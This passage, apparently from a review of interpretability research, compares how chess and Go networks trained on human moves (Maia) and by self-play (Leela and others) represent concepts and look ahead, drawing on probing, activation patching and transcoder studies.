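All 172 concepts describe the current board. Jiao and colleagues chose concepts that could be labelled without a search or human judgement, and they acknowledge that this leaves out planning over several moves and long-term positional judgement. Players of different strengths may differ most in these abilities. A low rating could weaken Maia-2's representation of what happens two moves later without changing its representation of threats, and these probes would not detect the difference.

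The probes also take as input an average of eight sets of activations, one for each of Maia-2's eight grids. Averaging could hide a concept's move from one grid to another and make some concepts look less readable than they are. This is a smaller problem after the second attention block, because Maia-2 itself averages the eight sets there before passing them to its output layer, so a change that disappears in the average can hardly affect the move it chooses.

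### Features found without a list in Maia-3

Both studies of Maia-2 looked for concepts that people had chosen in advance. Monroe and colleagues avoided this by using a transcoder on Maia-3. Because Maia-3 has separate activations for each square, they could see which positions activated a feature and where on the board it was active. Some features that seemed meaningless when they looked at whole positions became clear once they knew which square the feature was active on.

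The features they annotated include several textbook concepts. One is active on an enemy knight that the player's bishop is pinning, and another on an enemy king in danger of checkmate on its back rank. Others are narrower than anything on the probing lists:

- an empty square next to a rook in the corner
- a square to which the player can advance a pawn to attack an enemy bishop
- a square from which the player's knight could give check
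- a square such as f3 or b6 that has lost the support of a pawn in the opening
- a good square for a knight in positions arising from the Queen's Gambit, a popular opening

The list suggests that a network trained to predict human moves represents much more specific patterns than "fork" or "pin". Some of these features concern moves not yet played, such as the knight's check. As with forks, a network could recognise the arrangement on the current board without calculating ahead.

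Monroe and colleagues could not interpret two of the 20 features they examined in the first of the two layers they studied, and at least four in the second. A few others seemed to combine unrelated things, like one that was active either on a rook in the corner or on squares where a centre pawn could move. The team chose these two layers, out of eight, partly because early work suggested that their contents were the easiest to interpret, so the proportion of interpretable features may be lower in the rest of the network. They also used a version of Maia-3 from before the end of training.

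None of the annotations describes a typical human mistake, the kind of concept one might most expect training on human moves to add. The sample covers only 40 of 8,192 features, though, so this is weak evidence that the network has no such concepts. An annotator looking for chess patterns might also mark a feature for easily overlooked moves as uninterpretable, because the positions that activate it needn't look alike.

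The annotations are based on the positions that activated each feature most strongly. Monroe and colleagues did not check them against written rules, as Lin and colleagues did for some of Leela's features, or alter the features to see whether Maia-3's moves changed. The features are therefore evidence of what Maia-3 encodes, but not of what it uses to choose moves. It is also unclear how the features depend on the rating. The same features might be active for a novice and an expert but used differently by the network, which would fit Litman's finding that deeper attention heads matter more as Maia-3's rating rises.

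## Look-ahead and tactical computation in both kinds of network

The concepts researchers probed in Maia-2 all describe the current board. Concepts that depend on later moves reveal more about how a network computes. For example, when a knight sacrifice forces checkmate, the sacrifice is good only because of the move that follows.

A network looks ahead if it chooses a move partly by computing the effects of a later one. The experiments below mostly used networks without search, so any look-ahead had to happen in a single pass. As with forks, a network could find a sacrifice by recognizing a pattern, without looking ahead. To test for look-ahead, researchers change the activations that might carry information about the later move and check whether the network becomes less likely to choose the sacrifice.

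### Follow-up moves in Leela

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tested a Leela transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. The transformer learned from searches that an earlier Leela model ran during self-play.

In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If Leela looks ahead here, its activations should contain information about the rook move before it chooses the knight move. The team guessed that this information would be in the activations for h4, the rook's destination.

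"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best line of at least three half-moves. It excluded puzzles that a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve, since pattern recognition might be enough to solve those. It also excluded puzzles that the main network failed, because there would be no way to know which line to look for inside it. About 22,500 puzzles remained. In 83% of them, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece.

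For the patching experiment, the team made a small change to each position, such as adding or removing a piece. They chose changes that strongly affected Leela's top move but hardly affected the weaker network's, so that the difference would involve whatever the weaker network lacked. They then copied activations from the changed position into the original, one square and one layer at a time.

The effect is the change in the log odds of the correct first move, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the move's probability. In layer 10, patching the follow-up square lowered the log odds by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among squares with no special role, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%.

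In early layers, the important square was the one where the two positions differed. In middle layers it was the follow-up square, and in late layers it was the square where the first move lands. The squares of the opponent's reply did not stand out in the same way, and Jenner and colleagues don't know why.

An attention head in layer 12 seems to move information from the follow-up square to the first move's square. An attention head assigns each of the 4,096 pairs of squares a weight that determines how much information passes between them. Setting only the weight between the follow-up square and the first move's square to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

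The team also found heads whose attention matches the way a piece moves. Of the 360 heads, 22 match knight moves, 27 match bishop moves and 29 match rook moves. In the rook puzzle, they would stop the rook heads from carrying information out of h4, but leave the link to the rook's current square intact. Leela could still represent the rook's move to h4, but not what the rook would attack from there. In puzzles with longer solutions, this kind of intervention lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

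This result is the hardest to explain in terms of patterns. The rook isn't on h4 yet, but the choice of first move depends on heads that could compute what it would do there.

Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to predict where the follow-up move would land. The probe receives the first move's landing square, $t_1$, and gives each square $y$ a probability

$$P(t_3 = y \mid t_1) \propto \exp\left(h_y^\top U^\top V h_{t_1}\right)$$

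Here $h_y$ is the list of activations on square $y$, and $U$ and $V$ are learned matrices. The formula scores pairs of squares, much as an attention head does. The probe was correct in 92% of puzzles when applied to activations after layer 12, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

The 92% applies only to hard puzzles that Leela solves, so it doesn't measure how often Leela represents a follow-up move in ordinary positions. The effects were weaker in puzzles where the reply landed on a different square from the first move. Some of the mechanism may therefore be specific to sacrifices.

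Jenner and colleagues studied a single line of play in each puzzle. Cruz extended their work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) and found that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. He also found evidence that it considers several lines, although its behaviour varied greatly between positions.

### Solutions that disappear before the output

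Leela doesn't always play the move it finds by looking ahead. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) studies the same Leela network with the logit lens, which applies a network's output layer to its intermediate activations. This shows which move the network would choose if it stopped at a given layer.

The moves became stronger with depth, but most of the improvement came late. In a tournament between the layers, the policy from layer 5 was rated 993, the one from layer 11 was rated 1117, and the full network 2268. In many puzzles, though, the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not at the output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using Jenner and colleagues' selection criteria, they found 8,648 of them and 23,601 puzzles that Leela solved. They kept a forgotten puzzle only if Leela gave more than 50% probability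 to each of the player's later moves once the earlier ones had been played for it.

When they repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles, the follow-up square again had an unusually large effect, and so did the weight in the layer-12 head. The probe predicted the follow-up square in up to 79% of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones. Look-ahead therefore seems to work in these positions, though somewhat less clearly.

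In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3%, Leela chose a quiet move instead. To see what the late layers favour, Sandmann and colleagues took Stockfish scores such as king safety and calculated how much each layer's policy would change them on average:

$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\big[c(s_m) - c(s)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that layer $\ell$ gives to move $m$, $c(s)$ is the score of the current position, and $c(s_m)$ is the score after the move. Early and middle layers favoured moves that created threats or exposed the opponent's king. Later layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

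To test whether this shift causes the forgetting, the team changed the activations at layer 13 so that Leela put less weight on the opponent's threats. They worked out the direction of the change from ordinary positions, not from the puzzles. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 more than before and failed 129 that it had previously solved. Changes in random directions helped much less.

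This is good evidence that a preference for safe moves contributes to the failures, but it may not be the whole explanation. In the general set, the same change solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles, but it also solved 34.4% of those in which no layer had ranked the right move first, where there was no solution to restore. Making Leela more aggressive probably helps with puzzles in general, because their solutions are often sacrifices.

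The failures resemble Maia-2's at low ratings, where the network encoded a threat but chose a move that didn't address it. The cause must be different, though, because Maia-2 is trained to predict human moves, including weak players' blunders. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's self-play search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move. Self-play training would therefore have rewarded Leela for playing the solution if such positions had come up, which they probably didn't. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that Leela learned a preference for safety that works in most games and applied it to positions where it fails. A network can thus encode a concept and fail to use it even without human mistakes in its training data.

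### Tracing a move through a newer Leela network

Lin and colleagues examined BT4, a later and stronger Leela transformer that also has 15 layers and was trained by self-play. Without search, it chose correctly in 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles, 89.0% of mate-in-three puzzles and 70.7% of mate-in-five puzzles.

The team used transcoders, along with a similar method for attention, to break the network's computation into features. They removed features one at a time to find those that most affected the probability of a given move, then measured how removing one feature changed the activity of others. They call the resulting map a reasoning pathway.

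One of their cases is a knight sacrifice on g6 followed by a rook checkmate on h4, as in the puzzle from Jenner and colleagues. The pathway for the knight move includes a group of features for a rook attack on h4. Attention features, including one in the last layer, carry this information to g6. The example comes from a different Leela network and a different method, but it agrees with the earlier account of information moving from the follow-up square to the first move's square. It is only one position, and the team did not measure how common such pathways are.

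Their most detailed case is a rare failure. White can give checkmate at once by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, but BT4 gives this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. Removing White's own pawn from g2, which has no part in the checkmate, raised the probability of the mating move to 91.7%. Leaving the pawn on the board but removing the feature that detects it raised the probability to 90.6%.

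Lin and colleagues conclude that BT4 gave too much weight to defensive considerations involving the g2 pawn. This fits the preference for safety in the forgotten puzzles, although one position can't show that the two failures have the same cause.

The interventions also confirmed parts of the tactic. The black rook does not defend h7, so the queen is safe there. One feature marks the squares the rook defends. When the team copied that feature's activity onto h7, as if the rook defended the pawn there, the probability of the queen capture fell from 28.8% to 9.3%. BT4's choice therefore depends on whether an enemy piece could recapture. This is either a very short form of look-ahead or a learned rule that serves the same purpose.

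The team also compared the pathways of the network's two leading moves across many positions. The sets of the 100 most influential features for each move overlapped by 7.05% on average, compared with 0.17% for random sets. Overlap was measured as the number of shared features divided by the number in either set. It rose to 13.7% when both moves started from the same square. BT4 seems to compute support for different moves largely in parallel. Its output design encourages this, since it calculates each move's score from the activations on the starting and landing squares.

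### What the rating changes in Maia-3

Litman's work on Maia-3 is the closest counterpart for a network trained on human moves. His head-removal study, mentioned earlier, used the version with 23 million parameters and tested all 128 of its attention heads at 19 ratings. From the changes in a move's score, Litman calculated an average depth,

$$D = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, m_\ell}{\sum_\ell m_\ell}$$

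where $m_\ell$ is the total size of the changes from removing heads in layer $\ell$.

Suppose that heads in layer 2 have a total effect of 3 and heads in layer 5 have a total effect of 1. The average depth is then 2.75. If the effect of layer 5 rises to 3, the average depth becomes 3.5, even though layer 2 matters as much as before. (These numbers are invented.)

For each type of piece, Litman collected 500 positions in which a move forks the king and queen. The table shows how many layers deeper the average was at a rating of 2500 than at 700. The first column covers only positions where the fork was Maia-3's top choice at every rating.

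| Piece | Fork | Best other move | Blunder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | +0.52 | +0.22 | +0.21 |
| Bishop | +0.55 | +0.23 | +0.25 |
| Knight | +0.88 | +0.29 | +0.32 |
| Rook | +0.52 | +0.26 | +0.22 |

The margins of error are between 0.03 and 0.05. For all four pieces, the depth for forks increased at every 100-point step. More than half of the knight's increase came between 700 and 1100.

The last two columns are controls for the possibility that the average depth rose only because Maia-3 becomes more confident in a good move at higher ratings. The best other moves and the blunders became less likely as the rating rose, but their average depth still increased. Quiet moves, which attack nothing new, also shifted.

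Litman also checked the result without removing any heads. Using the logit lens, he found that a fork's score reached 75% of its final value later in the network at higher ratings.

The shift seems to happen because raising the rating adds deeper computation to what was already there. Among the heads responsible for knight forks, one in layer 2 had a roughly constant effect at all ratings, while the effects of two deeper heads grew four- to eightfold with rating, until they accounted for about 30% of the total at 2500.

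Litman edited the fork positions so that the same knight move only gave check or only attacked the queen. The shift was 0.40 layers for the check alone and 0.34 for the attack on the queen alone, compared with 0.86 for the full fork in the same set. At higher ratings, deeper layers therefore respond more to the full fork than the sum of its parts would suggest.

The shift towards deeper layers is consistent with Litman's point that stronger human players plan further ahead, but his puzzle results count against reading it as longer look-ahead. He measured how much more a puzzle's solution shifted than the best other move in the same position. If the deeper layers were used to calculate further ahead, the solutions to longer checkmates should have shifted more by this measure, but they didn't.

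| Puzzle type | Extra shift in layers |
|---|---|
| Knight fork of king and queen | +0.51 |
| Undefended piece | +0.24 |
| Checkmate in one | +0.15 |
| Checkmate in two | +0.10 |
| Checkmate in three | +0.12 |
| Sacrifice | +0.01 |

The differences between the three checkmate groups are within the margins of error, and the figure for sacrifices, where look-ahead was easiest to detect in Leela, is indistinguishable from zero. These results suggest that the shift depends more on the kind of tactic than on the number of moves involved. They don't show that Maia-3 lacks look-ahead, because the same look-ahead could take place at the same depth for every rating.

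### The head that seemed to detect forks

Two of Litman's earlier blog posts on a five-million-parameter Maia-3 show how easy it is to misinterpret such experiments. In *Fork Around and Find Out Part 2* (2026), Litman set the network to a very high rating and found that the score of a knight fork usually jumped at the attention step of layer 5. One head in that layer looked like a fork detector, because removing it displaced the fork as the top move in 62 of 100 positions, while removing any other head in the layer did so in at most 11.

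But every move in those experiments was a knight move. In *Fork Around and Find Out Part 3*, Litman repeated the test on pawn forks and found that removing the head made almost no difference. When he tested knight moves that weren't forks, the head raised the scores of good moves and lowered those of bad ones. It lowered the scores of bad moves by an average of 0.78 if they were quiet, but only 0.27 if they attacked something. Litman now describes it as a head that grades knight moves and gives the most support to forks of the king and queen.

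The correction also matters for the later study because the average-depth measure ignores whether a head supports or opposes a move. A deeper average for forks therefore need not mean that deeper heads detect forks. Litman's comparisons with other moves and edited positions only partly address this, because they show that forks differ but not what the heads compute.

### What the experiments allow one to compare

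The studies measured different things in different networks.

| Study | Network and training | Positions | Main measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jenner and colleagues | Leela, self-play | Hard puzzles it solves | Effect of the follow-up square on the first move |
| Sandmann and colleagues | The same Leela network | Puzzles solved only at intermediate layers | Look-ahead tests and share of puzzles recovered |
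| Lin and colleagues | Leela BT4, self-play | Case studies and positions from human games | Effect of each feature on a move's probability |
| Litman | Maia-3, human moves | Forks and other moves from human games | Average depth of the heads that affect a move |

The 0.88-layer shift in Maia-3 can't be compared with the 1.88 drop in log odds in Leela, because the first is a difference between two ratings in the same network and the second measures how much one square matters to a move. The studies give good evidence of look-ahead in some self-play networks but don't settle whether networks trained on human moves also look ahead.

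One similarity is that both kinds of training seem to produce attention heads that track where a knight can go. Jenner and colleagues found heads in Leela whose attention follows knight moves, and one of the deep heads Litman found in Maia-3 has a similar pattern. It tends to connect a valuable piece to squares from which a knight could fork it and another piece. However, knights move the same way in both sets of games, and both networks need to track knight moves for simple attacks as well as for look-ahead.

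No one seems to have published a version of Jenner and colleagues' look-ahead test for a Maia network. The test would be worth running because strong players calculate ahead, and a network that predicts their moves could benefit from doing the same. Maia-3 suits this test because it represents each square separately, so researchers could patch the activations for the square where a follow-up move lands, as in Leela. They could use Maia-3 at a low rating as the weaker network when selecting positions, then check whether patching that square has a larger effect as the rating rises.

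If the follow-up square had no special effect in Maia-3, the reason could be that the network is too shallow, rather than that it was trained on human moves. Maia-3 has only eight layers, while the head that carries information back to the first move is in layer 12 of a 15-layer network. Running the same test on a Leela network similar to Maia-3 in depth and size would help to separate the two explanations.

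## Direct comparisons between training regimes

Very few researchers have run the same test on both kinds of network. The clearest case is in Go, where *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022) fits the same probes to a network trained on recorded games and one trained by self-play.

### The same probes on two Go networks

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A group of stones needs at least one empty point next to it, which players call a liberty. The opponent captures the group by filling its last liberty.

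Tomlin and colleagues' human-move network learned to predict moves from 228,000 games and reached a rating of about 1900 on a Go website. The self-play network was ELF OpenGo, an open-source program similar to AlphaGo Zero. Its developers reported a rating above 5000. This rating comes from games between versions of the program and is inflated, but ELF OpenGo is certainly much stronger than the human-move network.

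The team took its labels from the Go Teaching Ladder, where volunteers reviewed other players' games move by move until 2016. It used 9,524 of these games, with 458,182 comments. For each of the 30 most frequent Go terms, the team fitted a probe to predict, from a network's activations, whether the comment on a position used that term. This let them test ideas that are hard to define by rule, such as "influence" and "shape", which the lists of chess concepts leave out.

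Comments are noisy labels because a reviewer may discuss a capture that never happens or omit an obvious threat. The team therefore also wrote rules to detect four board patterns: cuts, eyes, ladders and walls. They fitted a probe to every layer of both networks and reported the ROC AUC from the best layer, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Term | Rough meaning | Human-move network | Self-play network |
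|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | Attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Joseki | Standard local sequence of moves | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Ko | Repeated capture and recapture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Influence | Long-range effect of stones | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Reading | Calculating a coming sequence | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Atari | Threat to capture on the next move | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Eye | Empty space that a group surrounds | 0.67 | 0.73 |
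| Overplay | Overly aggressive move | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Shape | Quality of a group of stones | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Force | Requiring an immediate response | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Average of all 30 terms | | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Average of the four patterns | | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The two networks' scores correlated at 0.97. The self-play network scored higher on 24 of the 30 terms, tied on four, and scored lower on "reading" and "fuseki" (the opening). In both networks, probes found the four patterns most easily in early layers and the commentators' terms most easily in later ones.

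### How far the agreement goes

The correlation of 0.97 is partly due to the words themselves, so it does not show that the networks are nearly identical. "Force" and "up" have everyday meanings, so it is hard to predict from any network whether they appear in a comment. "Fuseki" is easy to predict because the number of stones on the board shows whether the game is still in the opening. Two very different networks could therefore rank the terms in much the same order. The correlation would also stay the same if every score for one network fell by 0.1. The small differences between the scores are better evidence that the networks encode these terms about equally well.

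Both networks processed the same positions with the same labels, which is an important strength of the comparison. The positions came from games between people, so if they favoured either network, it should have been the network trained on human moves.

But the networks differed in architecture, inputs and strength as well as in training. The human-move network's input sorts the stones by how many liberties they have and includes information about ko, while ELF OpenGo's includes several earlier positions. Tomlin and colleagues suggest that this difference in inputs may explain ELF OpenGo's lead on "ko", "eye" and "atari". The explanation is plausible for "ko", since earlier positions show stones being captured back and forth. It is less convincing for "atari", because a group is in atari when it has one liberty left and the human-move network receives that information directly, which should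 have given it the advantage.

The inputs don't explain the lead on "overplay" either. Tomlin and colleagues mention playing strength as a possible cause. Whether a move is too aggressive depends on whether the attack works, and a stronger network should be better at judging that.

Of the four patterns, ladders were the hardest for probes to detect in both networks. They were harder to detect in the network trained on human moves, which often misplayed them. This is a rare case where a difference in probe scores coincides with a difference in play. The networks' difference in playing strength could explain both.

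The team compared the human-move network with an untrained copy and found the terms significantly easier to read from the trained one. They report no such baseline for ELF OpenGo, so its architecture alone might account for part of its average lead of 0.02.

These confounds make the small gaps hard to explain, but they don't undermine the overall similarity. Training regime is one of four differences between the networks, which together produced an average gap of 0.02. It can't have had a large effect on how well probes can read these terms unless the other three differences happened to cancel it out. The result covers only terms people use, and Tomlin and colleagues did not test whether either network uses what the probes found.

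### Changing the games and keeping the architecture

Other researchers have trained the same architecture on different sets of games. Their networks are language models that learn from written records of moves and are never given the board position. The researchers test whether the models learn which piece is on each square, a more basic concept than a pin or a fork.

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) describes how this work began with the board game Othello. One team trained one network on 16 million games of random legal moves and another on 132,921 games between people. Researchers later used linear probes to read the board from the first network, and changed its moves by editing its internal representation of the board. The same techniques worked poorly on the network trained on human games. This could mean a network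 learns less about the board from human games, but the random dataset was also about 120 times as large.

Karvonen trained two chess networks of different sizes on 16 million human games from Lichess. Linear probes on the larger network identified the contents of a square with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for probes on an untrained network.

He then tested whether the network used this board. He chose a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted it from the network's activations, leaving the written record of the game unchanged. The edit raised the share of the network's moves that were legal on a board without that piece from 40.5% to 92.0%. Human games can therefore teach a network an accurate internal board that affects its moves, at least in chess and with enough games.

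Karvonen's network also learned about players' skill, although it never received their ratings. A probe classified players as rated below 1550 or above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for an untrained network. Games of random legal moves have no differences in skill for a network to learn.

The network also used its estimate of player skill. Karvonen started games with 20 random moves and had the network play on against Stockfish's weakest setting, where it scored 16.7%. When he shifted its activations in the direction associated with strong players, it scored 43.2%. In games from the normal starting position, the same kind of change raised its score only from 69.6% to 72.3%. Karvonen suggests that after random moves the network predicts the moves of weak players, and his probe did classify 99.4% of such games as weak play.

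In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained networks with the same 86-million-parameter architecture on human, engine or random games. The table shows how accurately linear probes read the board from the networks trained only to predict the next part of a move. The last column excludes empty squares that the probe labels correctly.

| Training games | Number of games | Accuracy, all squares | Accuracy, pieces |
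|---|---|---|---|
| Random legal moves | 500,000 | 84.2% | 60.1% |
| High-quality human games | 500,000 | 90.1% | 74.7% |
| Random legal moves | 2 million | 91.8% | 78.6% |
| Random legal moves | 10 million | 95.5% | 88.1% |
| Stockfish against other engines | 8 million | 96.4% | 88.6% |
| Human games from Lichess | 16 million | 97.0% | 91.8% |

When trained on 500,000 games each, the network trained on human games represented the board more accurately, the reverse of the Othello result. The largest human dataset also gave the highest accuracy overall, but the three largest datasets differ in size, and the number of games clearly matters a great deal.

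The human-trained networks may have scored higher partly because their probes had an easier task. Balogh and Jelasity fitted each of these probes to games from its network's own training set. In human games, many pieces stay on familiar squares, so a probe can do fairly well by guessing. Random games are less predictable and longer, averaging 97 half-moves compared with 70 for the Lichess games, and probes became less accurate as games went on.

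In a second experiment, much of the Lichess network's apparent grasp of the rules depended on staying in familiar positions. Balogh and Jelasity built an opponent that always picks the legal move most likely to provoke an illegal reply. They counted an attack as successful if the network made an illegal move or wrongly predicted that the game was over. When games started from openings in the network's own training data, the attack succeeded in under 40% of games against the Lichess network, compared with 97% against the network trained on 10 million random games. Against the Lichess network, the success rate rose to 67% after 20 random half-moves and 86% after 60.

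Balogh and Jelasity also concluded that the board their probes found has little effect on the predicted moves. In the last layer, the changes to the activations that would improve the board probe were almost unrelated to those that would improve the move prediction. This seems to contradict Karvonen's results, but his edits worked best in the middle of the network. When he edited only the fifth layer of his eight-layer network, 85.5% of its moves were legal on the altered board, compared with 42.5% when he edited only the last layer and 41.0% without an edit. The network may use the board in its middle layers and make little further use of it by the last layer.

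None of these networks learned by self-play. Even the one trained on Stockfish's games learned to predict single moves, many of them by weaker engines, from stored records, and was never given the probabilities a search assigned to the other moves. The experiments show that the source of the games affects what a network encodes, but they do not show what self-play adds.

### Human positions with an engine's evaluations

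A network can also learn from human positions while taking its training targets from an engine. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took positions from 10 million Lichess games and used Stockfish to evaluate every legal move in them, which produced 15.3 billion evaluations. Their largest network, with 270 million parameters, learned to predict these evaluations, and it plays the legal move it predicts to be best. Without search, it reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess.

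The network trained by Ruoss and colleagues falls between the two regimes. Its training positions are the kind a Maia network learns from, but its targets come from a search, as in self-play training. That search is Stockfish's, and Stockfish's evaluation network learned from an earlier version that relied on human rules of thumb, so the targets depend indirectly on human knowledge. Ruoss and colleagues also trained a version by what they call behavioural cloning, but it copies Stockfish's best moves rather than the moves people played.

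Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, probed the 270-million-parameter network for six strategic concepts. They took standard positions from an expert-compiled test suite and assembled another 240 from Chess960, a version of chess that shuffles the starting back-rank pieces so that memorised openings don't help. The network plays Chess960 much worse than standard chess.

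The table shows the accuracy of their sparse linear probes, which they fitted to standard positions and then tested on both kinds.

| Concept | Standard chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |
| Advancing the kingside pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Advancing the queenside pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
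| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% |

A knight outpost is a secure square for a knight deep in the opponent's half.

Lomasov and colleagues describe the drop in probe performance on Chess960 as 10–20% and conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. But the 18 drops they measured, across three kinds of probe and six concepts, ranged from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, and only four exceeded 10. The probes were also trained on standard chess positions, so they may have picked up details peculiar to those positions. In that case, a probe could miss a concept in Chess960 even if the network encoded it equally well there.

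Probes fitted only to Chess960 positions often did even worse. Lomasov and colleagues suggest that these positions are harder for the network to interpret. A simpler explanation is that 240 positions are too few to fit a probe on 1,024 activations.

Their other main finding is that probe accuracy fell with depth, from up to about 85% in the early layers they tested to between 50% and 65% by layer 15, near the output. They interpret this as a conflict between strong play and human-like concepts. If they are right, training on an engine's evaluations might push human concepts out of the later layers, and self-play might do the same.

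Several results count against that interpretation. Scores for most concepts in AlphaZero stayed level through its later blocks, so a network can become very strong without this decline. Some decline also occurs in networks trained on human games. In Karvonen's eight-layer network, the board was easiest to read at the sixth layer. Probes on Tomlin and colleagues' human-move network did best in the middle-to-late layers for most terms. The last layers of any network have to prepare its output, and they may drop or rearrange information the output doesn't need.

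Researchers could test the effect of the training targets directly by training a second copy of the network to predict the moves people played in the same positions. The Lichess games already contain those moves. If human concepts faded as much in the second copy, Stockfish's evaluations would not be the cause.

### One design for Maia-3 and Leela

The closest thing to a matched pair in chess is Maia-3 and Leela-CF, a Leela network that Monroe and colleagues built on the same Chessformer design. Both networks treat each square separately, score a move by combining the activations on its starting and landing squares, and forecast a win, draw or loss. They also use the same method to adjust attention to the geometry of the board, so that a rook's square can easily exchange information with squares on the same file.

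| | Maia-3 | Leela-CF |
|---|---|---|
| Games | People on Lichess | Leela's self-play |
| Move target | The move the person played | The search's move probabilities |
| Parameters | 79 million | 191 million |
| Layers | 8 | 15 |
| Activations per square | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Training steps | 1 million | 6 million |
| Earlier positions in the input | 7 | 7 |
| Other inputs | Both players' ratings | Castling rights, repetitions, side to move, and moves since the last capture or pawn move |

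Leela-CF and Maia-3 have the same number of activations per square, so a probe would have the same number of weights for both. However, Leela-CF is deeper, so a concept found only in Leela-CF might simply need more layers than Maia-3 has.

The inputs matter more for some concepts than for others. *UniMaia* (2026), which describes a system for steering human-like play with language, lists Leela's inputs in full. Leela receives 112 numbers for each square, four of which encode the players' remaining castling rights. Maia-3 must infer these rights from the current and earlier positions. A probe would find castling rights in Leela-CF even if training had taught it nothing about them. Monroe and colleagues report that Leela's extra inputs made no difference to performance in early experiments, so researchers could probably remove them with little effect on performance.

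The small versions mentioned earlier, with 4 and 5 million parameters, are a better match because both have eight layers and 256 activations per square. They differ in their inputs, and somewhat in the width of their internal processing steps and the length of training.

Monroe and colleagues did not compare the concepts in any of these pairs. They trained their transcoder only on Maia-3. They also split Maia-3's attention into a part that depends on the board's geometry and a part that depends on the content of the squares. For a given square, the geometric part was similar across positions (average correlation 0.77), while the content part varied more (0.23).

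For Leela-CF, Chessformer presents attention maps without such measurements. In one head, the geometric part covers the movements of many pieces early in the game and concentrates on king moves later. The paper shows that one design can work well with both kinds of training, but not whether the design learns the same concepts from each.

*UniMaia* suggests another way to make a matched pair, because its human-like player builds on Leela networks already trained by self-play. Researchers could copy such a network, train the copy further on human moves, and probe both versions, which would have the same architecture, size and inputs. The comparison would show which concepts training on human moves adds or weakens, but not which ones it can teach from scratch, since the copy would start with everything Leela had learned.

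It is also possible to compare networks without a list of concepts. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) gives a procedure for aligning two networks that process the same Othello games:

1. Record the activations of each network's last hidden layer.
2. Learn a matrix $W$ that transforms one network's activations until a classifier can't tell them from the other's.
3. Refine $W$ by pairing up corresponding activations and finding the transformation that best aligns the pairs.
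4. Measure the remaining similarity as the cosine of the angle between $W h_1$ and $h_2$, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the two networks' activations.

Measuring the similarity between the activations of Maia-3 and Leela-CF could detect differences that no human term describes. Comparing middle layers would be more informative than comparing the last layer, where activations should differ simply because the networks choose different moves. A low similarity would still not be enough to identify the concepts responsible.

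### What architecture can change by itself

Two networks can learn different things from the same games if their architectures differ. Monroe and colleagues trained small transformers on the same Leela games and changed only how the networks represent the relative positions of squares. The network using a simple method solved 61.0% of puzzles, while the one using their own method solved 64.2% and played 83 Elo stronger, with about 9% more parameters. The same change raised accuracy at predicting human moves from 54.7% to 55.4%, so it helped with both self-play and human training.

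The gap between convolutional networks and transformers is larger. When both played their top policy move, the convolutional Leela network with 195 million parameters was rated 2096, while Leela-CF, a transformer of about the same size, was rated 2374. Both learned from self-play, though not necessarily from the same games. Anyone who compared an original Maia, which is convolutional, with a recent Leela transformer could easily mistake an effect of architecture for an effect of human games.

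Differences in architecture are most likely to affect concepts that involve distant pieces. Suppose a bishop on a1 pins a knight on f6 to a king on h8. A convolutional network needs several layers to connect the three pieces, while a transformer can connect them in one. Probes might therefore find the pin much earlier in the transformer, even if both networks learned from the same games.

Monroe and Chalmers (2024) claim in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* that an earlier Leela transformer recognises some things that conventional engines struggle with, including fortresses, which are defensive arrangements that the stronger side can't break through. In a position from a game between Leela and Stockfish, their network gave 92.8% probability to the only drawing move and estimated a 76.3% chance of a draw. After examining 11 billion positions, Stockfish still evaluated the position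 as easily winning for the other side, and it continued to do so for over 100 moves.

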